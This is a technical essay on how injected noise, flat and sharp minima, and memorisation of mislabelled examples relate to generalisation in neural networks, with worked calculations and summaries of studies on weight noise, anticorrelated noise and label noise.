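A minimum for random labels isn't a minimum for the true ones, though, and the claim about noise needs memorising minima of the ordinary training loss. A theorem by Zhang and colleagues shows that these exist too. A two-layer network of rectifiers with 2n + k parameters can fit any labels on n examples with k input values each. If we add 50,000 other photographs with wrong labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with their true labels, a network with about 203,000 parameters can fit all 100,000, since each photograph has 3,072 input values. The fitted network fits the real training set perfectly but misclassifies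 all the other photographs.

### Description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued that flat minima generalise better. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, trace the reasoning to description length. Rounding the weights in a flat region barely changes the error, so a short description can specify them. A short description that accounts for many training answers probably reflects a pattern in them.

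For the same rise in loss, a weight with curvature 100 can vary over an interval a fifth as wide as one with curvature 4, so specifying it takes about 2.3 (log₂ 5) more bits.

Random labels have no pattern that would let a network store them in fewer bits. Each label from ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so a network that memorises 50,000 of them needs about 166,000 bits in its weights. This supports the premise that memorising minima are sharp, since storing information requires precise weights. But the small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters, so each would hold only 0.1 bits if the information were spread evenly. The tolerated interval for each weight would be 7% narrower, which corresponds to a curvature about 15% higher. In principle, a network could memorise the whole dataset without being very sharp in any direction. The argument therefore links memorisation to small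 volume but gives little reason to expect a large top curvature.

Keskar and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to large-batch training, where the minibatch noise is weaker, and linked its generalisation gap to sharp minima. They measured sharpness by the highest loss within a small distance of the minimum. Comparing batch sizes can't isolate the effect of sharpness, because changing the batch size changes the whole course of training.

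Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) provides more direct evidence because it seeks parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) take its success across datasets and tasks as a sign that flatter minima may be preferable, at least on average. They also say the correlation between low sharpness and good generalisation is still debated, citing Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) as part of that debate.

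### The volume of good and bad fits

The case for volume is stronger. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analyse a learner that draws its parameters uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. It has no preference for simple or flat solutions. Their main result assumes the following:

- The network consists of rectifiers, with width W, depth D and every weight between −M and M.
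- A fit means that every training prediction lies within a tolerance τ of its target.
- A smaller network, of width w and depth d, can reproduce the function behind the data to within τ/2.

With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong by more than τ is then at most of order

wdWD/n

for n training examples, leaving out logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. (Here d is a depth, not the number of parameters.) The large network has about W²D weights, so making it ten times wider multiplies the number of weights by 100 but the bound only by 10.

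The proof compares two volumes. A small network fits inside a large one in a great many ways. Its copied weights occupy part of each layer, while strongly negative biases and tiny inputs from the copied part keep the extra neurons at zero. The weights leading out of the extra neurons can take any value, because they carry no signal. For widths w = 10 and W = 1,000, this restricts about 10,000 of the million weights between two layers and leaves 990,000 free.

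Over ten layers, about 100,000 weights have to be close to particular values. If each must lie in an interval 1% as wide as its full range, these copies occupy about 10^−200,000 of all parameter settings. Bad fits, meaning networks that fit the training data but are wrong on at least 10% of inputs, are rarer still. A network with that error rate fits n random examples with a probability of at most 0.9ⁿ, so on average over training sets, bad fits occupy at most a share 0.9ⁿ of the parameter settings. With 5 million examples, that limit is about 10^−229,000. The bad fits therefore have less than 10^−28,000 times the volume of the good ones, even though the network has twice as many weights as examples.

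The calculation includes the volume of every bad fit, however many separate minima they form. It therefore accounts for the possibility that there are far more memorising minima than good ones, which a comparison of single minima would miss. Madhow and Wang also extend their classification results to a Gibbs distribution restricted to parameters that fit the data. A noisy run that approached this distribution would very probably generalise.

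The theorem doesn't limit how long that would take, and Madhow and Wang say drawing fits uniformly isn't feasible in practice. The preference for good fits also comes from the architecture. Noise would only be a way of sampling them, and gradient descent without noise might find them just as reliably.

With m corrupted labels, the bound weakens to W(wD + m)d/n, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If 1% of the labels are wrong and W is 1,000, the term Wm/n alone equals 10. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information in a case where protection against memorisation would matter.

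### Sharpness can change while the function stays the same

Dinh and colleagues showed that a rectifier network has sharp and flat versions that make identical predictions. For example, a network with weights a and b can predict b × max(0, ax) for input x. If it is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, the loss for positive a is ½(ab − 1)², and every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. The Hessian at such a pair has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), so its eigenvalues, which measure curvature, are 0 and a² + b².

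| a | b | Prediction for input x | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | max(0, x) | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | max(0, x) | 100.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | max(0, x) | 10,000 |

All three networks produce the same output for every input, so they have the same test error and have memorised the same things. The same rescaling can be applied between the layers of larger networks, and Dinh and colleagues prove that it can make the largest curvature of almost any minimum arbitrarily high.

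Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition also fails under this rescaling. The curve ab = 1 is infinitely long, so the connected region of low loss around each minimum has infinite volume, and all minima are equally flat by this definition. Madhow and Wang avoid the problem by keeping the weights between −M and M.

In response, several researchers have proposed measures of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) introduces one, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) another, based on the entropy of the Hessian. A simple version uses the curvature of the loss as each weight changes by a percentage of its size. In the two-weight network, this curvature is a²b² for either weight, which equals 1 in every row of the table. According to *Rényi Sharpness*, invariant measures can still differ in how well they track generalisation.

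These measures strengthen the flat-minimum hypothesis more than the case for noise. Injected Gaussian noise has the same size for every weight, so its effect depends on the ordinary curvature. A change of 0.01 in b moves the prediction for input 1 by 0.01 when a is 1, but by 0.1 when a is 10. Over a long run, the noise tends to move the weights toward the flattest part of the curve, around a = b = 1, which changes none of the network's predictions. Noise can therefore lower a network's sharpness without removing any memorisation, so an experiment that measures only sharpness can't show whether memorisation has been removed.

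### Sharp for one example, flat for the training set

Studies of single examples tend to support the premise. If a network has memorised a photograph, small changes to the weights involved make the loss on that photograph rise quickly. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, accept this but find the opposite for the average loss over a dataset. The loss on each memorised example curves sharply in its own direction, but few other examples depend on that direction, so the average loss looks flat along it. The average loss stays curved along directions that many examples share.

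Suppose that the loss on one memorised example has curvature 1,000 in a direction that doesn't affect the loss on the other 49,999 examples. The training loss, averaged over all 50,000 examples, then has curvature 1,000/50,000 = 0.02 in that direction. If every example's loss has curvature 1 in some other direction, the training loss also has curvature 1 there, which is 50 times sharper.

Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier with 86 million parameters, trained on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images. They estimated the curvature of the loss and removed the flattest components from some weight matrices in the first and last layers.

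| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly labelled images given their random label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Randomly labelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on validation images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

Removing flat directions erased most of the memorisation and improved generalisation. This is strong evidence against the usual premise that memorising minima are sharp, at least for memorised labels in a network that has also learned the general pattern.

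Noise may still erase memories. In the quadratic approximation, noise eventually adds 1/(2β) to the average training loss for each curved direction. If all N examples share a direction, each one's loss rises by 1/(2β). If only one example depends on it, the whole increase comes from that example, whose loss rises by N/(2β). For N = 50,000 and β = 50,000, that rise is 0.5, enough to lower the probability of a memorised label from near certainty to about 0.6. At the same temperature, noise in a shared direction raises each example's loss by only 0.00001.

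By this calculation, noise erases memories selectively because they lie in flat directions, and the run never has to leave a sharp minimum. However, noise also adds to the training loss, and the increase grows with the number of curved directions. At β = 50,000, it is only 0.01 for a network with 1,000 curved directions but 10 for one with a million, which would no longer fit anything. Noise also fills the flat directions with random values, whereas Merullo and colleagues emptied them. These random values can raise the loss on new data, as the two-parameter regression showed.

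The curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs may be another sign of memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares this curvature on training and validation images in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The two curvatures start to differ at about the stage of training when the model starts to memorise, but the measure doesn't show how often the model copies a particular image. It also provides little evidence about gradient noise, which moves the parameters rather than the inputs.

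### The flattest regions

Galli and colleagues found that the flattest point reachable in training can be useless, so flatter is not always better. They trained networks on sets of 5,000 images with very large learning rates, computing the gradient on all the images at every step and adding no noise. With squared error and K classes, the largest curvature can't fall below 2/K. The last layer adds a bias to each of its K outputs, and the loss averages the K squared errors, so the second derivative with respect to each bias is 2/K.

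Some runs reached this limit within about 100 steps and then stayed at chance accuracy. In at least one layer, over 95% of the neurons output zero, and almost no gradient reached the inner layers. The points where these runs got stuck were saddles, not minima. Other runs stayed slightly above the limit and often reached a low training loss and a high test accuracy. Keeping the learning rate below K turned failing runs into successful ones.

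The flat saddles don't fit the training data, so they can't show whether memorising minima are sharper than good ones. Galli and colleagues warn against comparing the flatness of points with different training losses. Their result matters for strong noise because a Gibbs distribution at high temperature gives more weight to broad regions even when the fit is poor, and their experiments show that extremely flat regions with chance accuracy exist in ordinary image classifiers.

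### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

Experiments with wrong labels suggest that one minimum can both memorise and generalise. This also conflicts with the premise, which treats memorising and generalising minima as separate. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Even when 80% of the training examples had wrong answers, the networks learned the rule internally, though it was hidden because they also had to reproduce the wrong answers.

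Liu and Lu recovered the rule by treating each neuron's weights as a wave and keeping only the strongest frequency. The filtered network had nearly perfect test accuracy, while the remaining frequencies mostly held the wrong answers. A less specialised method that assigned whole neurons to either the rule or the memories worked less well, so the rule and the memories seem to share neurons.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, found something similar in image classifiers. In most networks trained on partly shuffled labels, at least one layer contained enough information to classify new images better than the network itself did. In many cases, changing only the last layer's weights improved the network's test accuracy without further training.

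If a network has already learned the rule, changing the parts that store exceptions may be enough to prevent memorisation, without moving to another basin. Kramers' law and basin volumes, which describe moves between minima, would then be the wrong tools for predicting how noise affects memorisation.

### When memorisation helps

Feldman argues that accurate learning sometimes requires memorisation. Natural categories contain many subgroups, such as breeds of dog photographed from unusual angles, and most of these subgroups are rare. In a training set of n examples, many appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they hardly matter, but others make up about 1/n of all data, and memorising their single example improves predictions for the whole subgroup. A learner can't tell the two kinds apart from one example, so it has to memorise both to avoid missing the useful ones.

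Feldman calculates how much test error rises when a learner doesn't fit rare examples, using 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. Failing to fit one of them raises the expected test error by at least 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. A learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error, which is about 15% with ten classes.

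The argument can extend to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, its label may still be the best available guess. But if it belongs to a common subgroup, the other examples show the right label, and memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful. In the calculation with private directions, the noise raises the loss by N/(2β) whether the example is mislabelled or rare but useful, so it would erase what the model memorised about the hairless dog as well as the mislabelled one.

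Feldman and Zhang later looked for memorised examples in standard image datasets. They found outliers and mislabelled images, but also unusual images with correct labels. Removing the memorised examples from training significantly lowered test accuracy. Feldman also notes that models trained with differential privacy, which prevents them from memorising individual labels, have higher test errors.

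How far the theory applies is less certain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that some of the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, proposing that models can combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

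Some of what language models memorise is useful. When Merullo and colleagues removed flat directions from a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of memorised passages that it reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 66–74% on mathematics and 74–86% on recalling facts without a source text, where recall of rare facts fell most.

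In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) calculate the trade-off exactly for simple learners. In their model, most training labels follow a rule and the rest are random "facts". The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts it has seen. A penalty on large weights controls the balance between the two.

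With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, no learner can get the rule's error below 20.1%. A linear classifier trained with squared error reaches 20.8% at the best penalty, but no penalty lets it both recall the facts and generalise reasonably well. Kernel regression, which behaves like an extremely wide network with a fixed hidden layer, can also reach 20.8%. It can use the linear part of its features for the rule and the nonlinear part to store facts. With rectifier features, it can recall the facts almost perfectly and still apply the rule well.

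For many kernels, however, the penalty that gives the lowest error on the rule also worsens recall, so reducing memorisation does improve generalisation there. On a version of the task built from CIFAR-10, deeper networks that learn their own features largely avoided this trade-off, improving generalisation while still recalling the facts. Farné and colleagues vary a weight penalty, and injected noise might affect recall and generalisation differently. But where a network can store exceptions with so little loss of accuracy on the rule, erasing them with noise would worsen recall and improve generalisation only slightly, if at all.

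## Noise added before or after the gradient is computed

Gradient noise and weight noise can use the same random numbers and still behave very differently. With weight noise, the algorithm computes the gradient at randomly shifted parameters:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + δ), with δ from N(0, σ²I)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shift in each weight, not of the noise in the gradient. From a given point, a step with gradient noise is on average the same as a step of plain gradient descent. Adding noise to the weights before computing the gradient changes the average step, and this change acts as a penalty on curvature.

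### The trace penalty

Expand the slope for parameter i around θ:

∂ᵢL(θ + δ) = ∂ᵢL + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ (∂ᵢHⱼₖ)δⱼδₖ + …

The factor ∂ᵢHⱼₖ is the rate at which an entry of the Hessian changes as θᵢ changes. Averaging over the draws removes the middle term, because δ has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different coordinates average to zero and each square averages to σ². What remains is

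∂ᵢL + (σ²/2) ∂ᵢ(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …) = ∂ᵢ[L + (σ²/2) Tr H]

The trace Tr H is the sum of all the curvatures. So gradient descent with weight noise is, on average, gradient descent on the training loss plus σ²/2 times this sum. This approximation leaves out terms of order σ⁴ and higher.

A simple test is the loss ½θ² + a(sin θ − θ), which has its minimum at zero and curvature 1 − a sin θ, which is lower to the right of the minimum. The penalty moves the minimum to about aσ²/2. With a = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.0025, and averaging the loss exactly over Gaussian shifts puts the minimum at 0.00249. On a quadratic loss, the trace of the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the penalty has no effect.

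Neural-network researchers knew of such penalties by the early 1990s. *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning* expands the error in the same way for noise proportional to each weight and finds two added terms. The first grows with the squared sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. The second is multiplied by the output error, so it vanishes when the network fits its training data.

Weight noise also causes only small fluctuations in the parameters themselves. On a quadratic with curvature λ, their long-run variance is ηλσ²/(2 − ηλ), which is only 0.5% of σ² for η = 0.01 and λ = 1. The training loss at the unshifted parameters can therefore be low even when the shifts are large.

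### What the penalty does to a memorised example

Because the trace of an average is the average of the traces, weight noise raises the expected loss on each training example by σ²/2 times that example's trace, regardless of the number of other examples.

This matters for memorised examples, whose private directions look flat in the training loss. If the loss on a mislabelled photograph has curvature 1,000 in such a direction, weight noise with σ = 0.1 raises that loss by 5. Suppose the network would give the wrong label a probability of 1% if it hadn't memorised it, a loss of 4.6. Memorising the label then results in a higher loss on the photograph than not memorising it. At σ = 0.01 the noise adds only 0.05, so memorising the label still lowers the loss.

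The same noise also perturbs the weight directions that the examples share. At σ = 0.1, a thousand shared directions of curvature 1 add another 5 to the loss on every example, which would ruin the fit. Weight noise can single out memorised examples only if their private curvature is large compared with the curvature they share with other examples.

With cross-entropy loss, a network can also lower the penalty by making more confident predictions. For two classes, the curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the training label, and this factor is 90 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.9. The trace therefore falls while the wrong label stays memorised, unless the outputs also become much more sensitive to the weights.

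### Anticorrelated noise

An algorithm can get the same effect by adding noise after the step, if it takes each draw back one step later. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, call this method Anti-PGD, for anticorrelated perturbed gradient descent:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ) + ξₙ₊₁ − ξₙ

Each ξ is an independent draw with standard deviation σ. Two consecutive noise terms share one draw with opposite signs, so their correlation is −½.

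To see the equivalence, define φₙ = θₙ − ξₙ, the parameters without their latest draw. Subtracting ξₙ₊₁ from both sides of the update gives

φₙ₊₁ = φₙ − η∇L(φₙ + ξₙ)

This is weight noise acting on φ. The actual parameters θ are the same path with the current shift included.

The intermediate draws cancel, so after t steps in a flat direction only ξₜ − ξ₀ remains, whereas independent noise leaves the sum of t draws. The table compares the two for η = 0.01 and draws with a standard deviation of 0.01 that are not multiplied by the learning rate.

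| Curvature | Spread with independent noise | Spread with anticorrelated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.010 |
| 0, after 10,000 steps | 1 | 0.014 |

The first two rows give long-run standard deviations, calculated from the exact variances that Orvieto and colleagues derive. Drift along flat directions can make a noisy run generalise worse, and anticorrelated noise avoids this drift.

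They also prove a convergence theorem for noise that takes the values σ and −σ with equal probability. For a smooth enough loss, and with suitable learning rates and run lengths, the average squared gradient of L + (σ²/2) Tr H falls to a small tolerance plus an error of order σ³. That error is too large for the theorem to show much about flatness. Along a valley of perfect fits, the gradient of L is zero and the squared gradient of the penalty is of order σ⁴, which is smaller than σ³ when the noise is weak, so a run could satisfy the bound without moving along the valley.

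### The widening valley

A loss with one curved direction shows the movement more directly:

L(u, v) = ½v²‖u‖²

Here v is a single number and u is a vector with d entries. Every point with v = 0 is a global minimum. At these points, the curvature is ‖u‖² in the v direction and zero in the u directions, so the flattest minima are those with small ‖u‖. Gradient descent stops at the first minimum it reaches.

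Start on the floor and add independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate after each step. The noise in u raises ‖u‖² by ds² per step on average. The noise in v lets the gradient pull u inward, by about 2ηv²‖u‖² per step. Since v moves in a quadratic with curvature ‖u‖², its variance settles at about s²/(2η‖u‖²). The inward pull is then s² on average, and the net change in ‖u‖² is

ds² − s² = (d − 1)s² per step

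With more than one flat direction, independent noise pushes the run towards sharper minima.

For weight noise, the loss averaged over the shifts is exactly ½(v² + σ²)(‖u‖² + dσ²). On the valley floor, where v = 0, its gradient in u is σ²u, so each step multiplies u by about 1 − ησ². Anticorrelated noise shrinks u in the same way, apart from the latest draw.

With d = 100, η = 0.01, a starting value of ‖u‖² = 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, independent noise doubles ‖u‖² in about 1,000 steps. The drift continues until ‖u‖² comes close to 2/η = 200, where v begins to swing widely and pulls u back. Anticorrelated noise of the same size reduces ‖u‖², as desired, but takes about 350,000 steps to halve it. Its initial effect is about 500 times weaker than that of independent noise.

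Orvieto and colleagues prove a version of this comparison. The run starts at v = 0 with ‖u‖² = D, the noise takes the values ±σ, and the learning rate is α/(2D) for some α between 0 and 1. The variance σ² may not exceed α³D/2 or D/(8α). Their theorem has two parts:

- With independent noise and d ≥ 2/α², the long-run average of ‖u‖² is at least D/α.
- With anticorrelated noise and σ² ≤ αD/(2d), it is at most αD, in any number of dimensions.

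For α = 0.25, the curvature either grows at least fourfold or falls to at most a quarter. The printed proof of the first part requires d ≥ 2/α⁴, a stronger condition than the theorem states. At α = 0.25, this means at least 512 dimensions instead of 32. In the paper's simulation with d = 100, independent noise still pushed ‖u‖² past D/α. The proof needs so many dimensions because it assumes v takes its largest possible value at every step. With a typical value of v, the outward drift appears once d reaches 2.

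### Why independent noise still prefers flat minima, point for point

The outward drift in the widening valley is compatible with the Gibbs distribution favouring low log det H, which produces an inward pull. The only nonzero curvature is ‖u‖², so the penalty (1/2β) log det H equals (1/2β) log ‖u‖². With 1/β = s²/(2η), descending this penalty lowers ‖u‖² by s² per step, which is exactly the inward pull. The random walk along the valley floor contributes the outward part, ds².

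The same result follows from counting minima, which are sharper farther out. The Gibbs density at a minimum, integrated over v, is proportional to 1/‖u‖, so a minimum twice as far out has half the weight. But when d = 100, the sphere of minima at twice the distance has 2⁹⁹ times the area. Noisy gradient descent therefore spends nearly all its time near sharp minima, even though any one flat minimum has more weight than any one sharp minimum.

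One formula covers the penalties from both kinds of noise. Suppose the parameters, including any shift, fluctuate around the valley floor with covariance matrix C. The Taylor expansion above then gives an average slope of ½ Σⱼₖ (∂ᵢHⱼₖ)Cⱼₖ in a direction i along the valley. Weight noise has C = σ²I, so this is the slope of (σ²/2) Tr H. Under independent gradient noise, the parameters spread less in steep directions, with C = H⁻¹/β, so it is the slope of (1/2β) log det H. The gradient-noise penalty therefore depends on relative changes in curvature. It falls by the same amount when a curvature drops from 100 to 50 as when one drops from 0.02 to 0.01, whereas the trace penalty falls 5,000 times as much in the first case.

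Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, prove how noisy gradient descent moves along such valleys as the learning rate goes to zero. With weight noise whose σ also goes to zero, it follows a smooth, deterministic path that descends ½ Tr H along the set of perfect fits. With gradient noise, it walks randomly on that set and drifts towards lower log det H, computed from the nonzero curvatures. Their theorems assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the set.

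The two movements also differ in speed. Weight noise takes about 1/(ησ²) steps to move the parameters appreciably, and gradient noise takes about 1/s² steps, where s is the size of the noise in the step itself. With η = 0.01 and a noise scale of 0.1 for both, weight noise needs about 10,000 steps. Gradient noise needs about 100 steps if it is added outside the learning rate, but about a million if it is multiplied by the learning rate, because s is then 0.001. A comparison "at the same noise scale" can therefore favour either method, depending on whether the learning rate multiplies the gradient noise.

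### Experiments with anticorrelated noise

Orvieto and colleagues (2022) tested the method on three problems whose training data allow many perfect or nearly perfect fits. The first is linear regression with squared parameters, where the prediction for an input x is the sum of xⱼwⱼ². There were 100 parameters and 40 training examples, and only 10 of the true coefficients were nonzero. The learning rate was 0.1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05.

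The second problem, matrix sensing, is to recover an unknown 20 × 20 matrix of rank 5 from 100 random linear measurements. The model represents the matrix as UUᵀ, and gradient descent trains the 400 entries of U with a learning rate of 0.001 and noise of 0.1.

Orvieto and colleagues found that, on both problems, anticorrelated noise gave the lowest test error and the lowest trace at every combination of three learning rates and three noise levels. They found no setting in which independent noise did better. Minibatch training improved the final test loss at small learning rates but became unstable at large ones.

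These problems suit the trace penalty unusually well. In the regression with features of equal average size, the trace at a perfect fit is about twice the sum of the coefficients wⱼ². The lasso, a standard method for finding solutions with few nonzero coefficients, penalises the same sum, and the true solution had few nonzero coefficients. In matrix sensing, the trace penalty similarly favours low-rank solutions.

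The regression also shows how the penalty can discourage memorisation. Suppose a network of this kind can fit 40 identical targets of 1 either through one feature that all the examples share or through 40 features that each appear in a single example. If every feature has an average square of 1, each single-example feature must have the value √40 where it appears. The shared fit then has a trace of 2, and the memorising fit has a trace of 2√40, or about 12.6. This advantage depends on the scaling. If every feature instead has the value 1 where it appears, both fits have the same trace and therefore the same penalty.

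Independent noise was also very strong at the settings above. Noise of 0.1 added outside the learning rate at η = 0.001 gives a temperature of 5, which on a quadratic would raise the loss by 2.5 for every curved direction. Anticorrelated noise moves each parameter by only about 0.1. This smaller movement is an advantage of the method, but it means the two runs differ in more than the correlation of their noise.

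The third problem was image classification on CIFAR-10 with a network similar to ResNet-18. To keep minibatch noise small, Orvieto and colleagues used batches of 7,500 images, about a seventh of the training set, with a learning rate of 0.05 and momentum of 0.9. They compared this with ordinary training on batches of 128. After 250 epochs they switched off the injected noise so each run could settle in the nearest minimum. A network of this type has about 11 million parameters, so even noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter keeps the weights a distance of about 33 from the point they fluctuate around.

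Over three runs, anticorrelated noise led to a flatter minimum and higher test accuracy than independent noise, and tuning the noise level didn't eliminate the difference. Anticorrelated noise also ended ahead of ordinary minibatch training, although minibatch training was sometimes better early on.

They then reversed the order, running large-batch training without noise until it converged and adding noise from epoch 75. Training immediately became unstable, and they think it probably jumped between minima several times. Anticorrelated noise brought accuracy close to that of minibatch training, even without a final noise-free phase. Independent noise recovered much less accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that noise can move a network from a worse solution to a better one, as long as the noise doesn't accumulate.

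The lower trace is harder to interpret because some of the drop could come from larger weights. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside it, so doubling the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged but divides the curvatures in those weights by four. Rescaling alone can't explain the gain in test accuracy, though larger weights also make each step relatively smaller.

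### Noise in wide networks

Shifting every weight at once causes trouble in wide networks. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, work this out for a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity. With random shifts E₁ and E₂ of standard deviation 1, its output for an input x becomes

(W₂ + σE₂)(W₁ + σE₁)x = W₂W₁x + σ(W₂E₁ + E₂W₁)x + σ²E₂E₁x

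The terms with a single shift produce the trace penalty. The product E₂E₁ sums one random contribution per hidden unit, so its effect on the loss grows with the width of the hidden layer.

With one output, inputs of length 1, and both W₂ and W₁x of length 1, the penalty is σ² and the extra term is σ⁴/2 times the number of hidden units. At σ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.0025, and the extra term is 0.00016 with 50 hidden units, 0.0009 with 300 and 0.016 with 5,000. The extra term doesn't depend on the weights, so in this linear case it doesn't change which weights are best. But the gradients that come with it are so noisy that training can't reach those weights.

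The remedy is to add noise to only one randomly chosen layer at each step, so that noise terms from different layers are never multiplied together. With M layers, multiplying the noise by √M keeps the average penalty the same. In a test on synthetic data, a linear network with 50 hidden units minimised the penalised loss whether noise was added to one layer at a time or to all layers at once. With 300 units, only layer-wise noise brought the loss close to its minimum.

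The advantage also held in nonlinear networks trained on 1,024 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, layer-wise noise raised test accuracy, but shifting all the weights together was not an effective regulariser.

On a full ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in small batches, the baseline reached about 94.4% test accuracy. Layer-wise noise, switched off for the last 15 of 150 epochs, raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, averaged over three runs. The trace penalty therefore removed about one error in twenty from a well-tuned baseline that already had minibatch noise. Noise in all the weights helped only when it was very weak, and it lowered accuracy once σ exceeded 0.1.

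### How many draws to average

The trace penalty is an average effect, so it should be the same whether each step uses the gradient at one random shift or the mean gradient over many. In *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) report experiments that suggest the noise has another effect too. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with weight noise and gradients over the whole training set. All three reached lower sharpness and higher test accuracy than without noise. In the fully connected network, averaging fewer shifts per step gave lower sharpness at each of three learning rates.

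Their explanation is a lower limit of stability. During ordinary gradient descent on a neural network, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then to hover there. Weight noise lowers that ceiling. On the quadratic ½λm², the average loss after a step with k averaged shifts falls only if

λ < (2/η) × m²/(m² + σ²/k)

With η = 0.01 and m = σ = 0.1, the curvature limit is 100 for a single shift and 180 for nine, compared with 200 without noise. The largest curvature in the trained networks closely followed the predicted limit. Above the limit, the noise makes the run unstable and drives it out of the sharp region, but too much noise made some runs diverge.

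The curvature multiplies weight noise but not gradient noise. This may partly explain why weight noise helped on a classification task in An's 1996 comparison, while noise added to the weight changes had practically no effect.

Usually one random shift of the weights serves a whole minibatch. Leblanc and colleagues gave each example its own shift by adding noise to the outputs of each layer. This works because if each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the sum that a unit computes from input x shifts by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖. Their method reached a test error of 62.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.1% for one shift per batch. Averaging 128 draws per example instead of using one raised the error from 61.9% to 62.6%.

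More elaborate noise schemes helped little. Scaling the noise by the average squared gradient of each weight gave a test error of 62.1%, and scaling it by the inverse gave 64.6%. The amount of noise mattered more. At σ = 0.08, a shift per batch raised the error to 72.1%, which was worse than no noise. These results are for a small network trained with Adam, and without the matching training errors, we can't tell whether any improvement came from less memorisation or easier optimisation.

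### Label noise

Random errors in the labels also produce the trace penalty. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, averaged over N examples, and each step adds fresh noise of standard deviation τ to every label. At a perfect fit, the gradient noise has covariance (τ²/N)H. This noise is strong in steep directions and zero in flat ones, so the parameters spread equally in all curved directions, as they do with minibatch noise on least squares. Their variance in each of these directions is ητ²/(2N), so by the formula for C, the penalty is (ητ²/4N) Tr H.

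Label noise therefore acts like weak weight noise, without a random walk along the valley. For η = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is equivalent to shifting each weight by 0.035 with 40 examples, or by 0.001 with 50,000. Training in minibatches strengthens the effect, because the batch size then replaces N. Shalova and colleagues recover the same penalty in their small-step limit. In that limit, training with label noise follows a deterministic path and takes about 1/η times as long as training with weight noise when σ = τ. Damian, Ma and Lee reach the same conclusion in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021).

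A more recent result addresses memorisation directly and doesn't rely on flatness. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study inputs made of two patches. One patch contains a fixed signal whose sign gives the label, and the other contains random numbers unrelated to the label. A network can fit the n training examples by learning the signal or by memorising the random patches. The proof is for a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained, and each unit squares its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise.

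The theorem covers weak signals, whose length is at most about 1/√n times that of the random patch, and requires the patch dimension d to be at least about n². Under these conditions, gradient descent drives the training loss as low as desired but leaves a test error of at least 24%. If the algorithm instead flips each label with a small probability at every step, the training loss stays well above zero and the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²), where C is a constant.

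Signal learning and memorisation both grow exponentially at first, but memorisation grows faster. Once the network is confident about a training label, an ordinary step changes little, while a step with a flipped label produces a large gradient that undoes some of the memorisation. With a flip probability of 10%, these effects balance when the network gives the label a probability of 90%, and memorisation then fluctuates around a fixed level. The signal appears in every example, so the effects of the random flips on signal learning largely average out. Huang and colleagues prove that signal learning keeps growing until it determines the predictions on new data.

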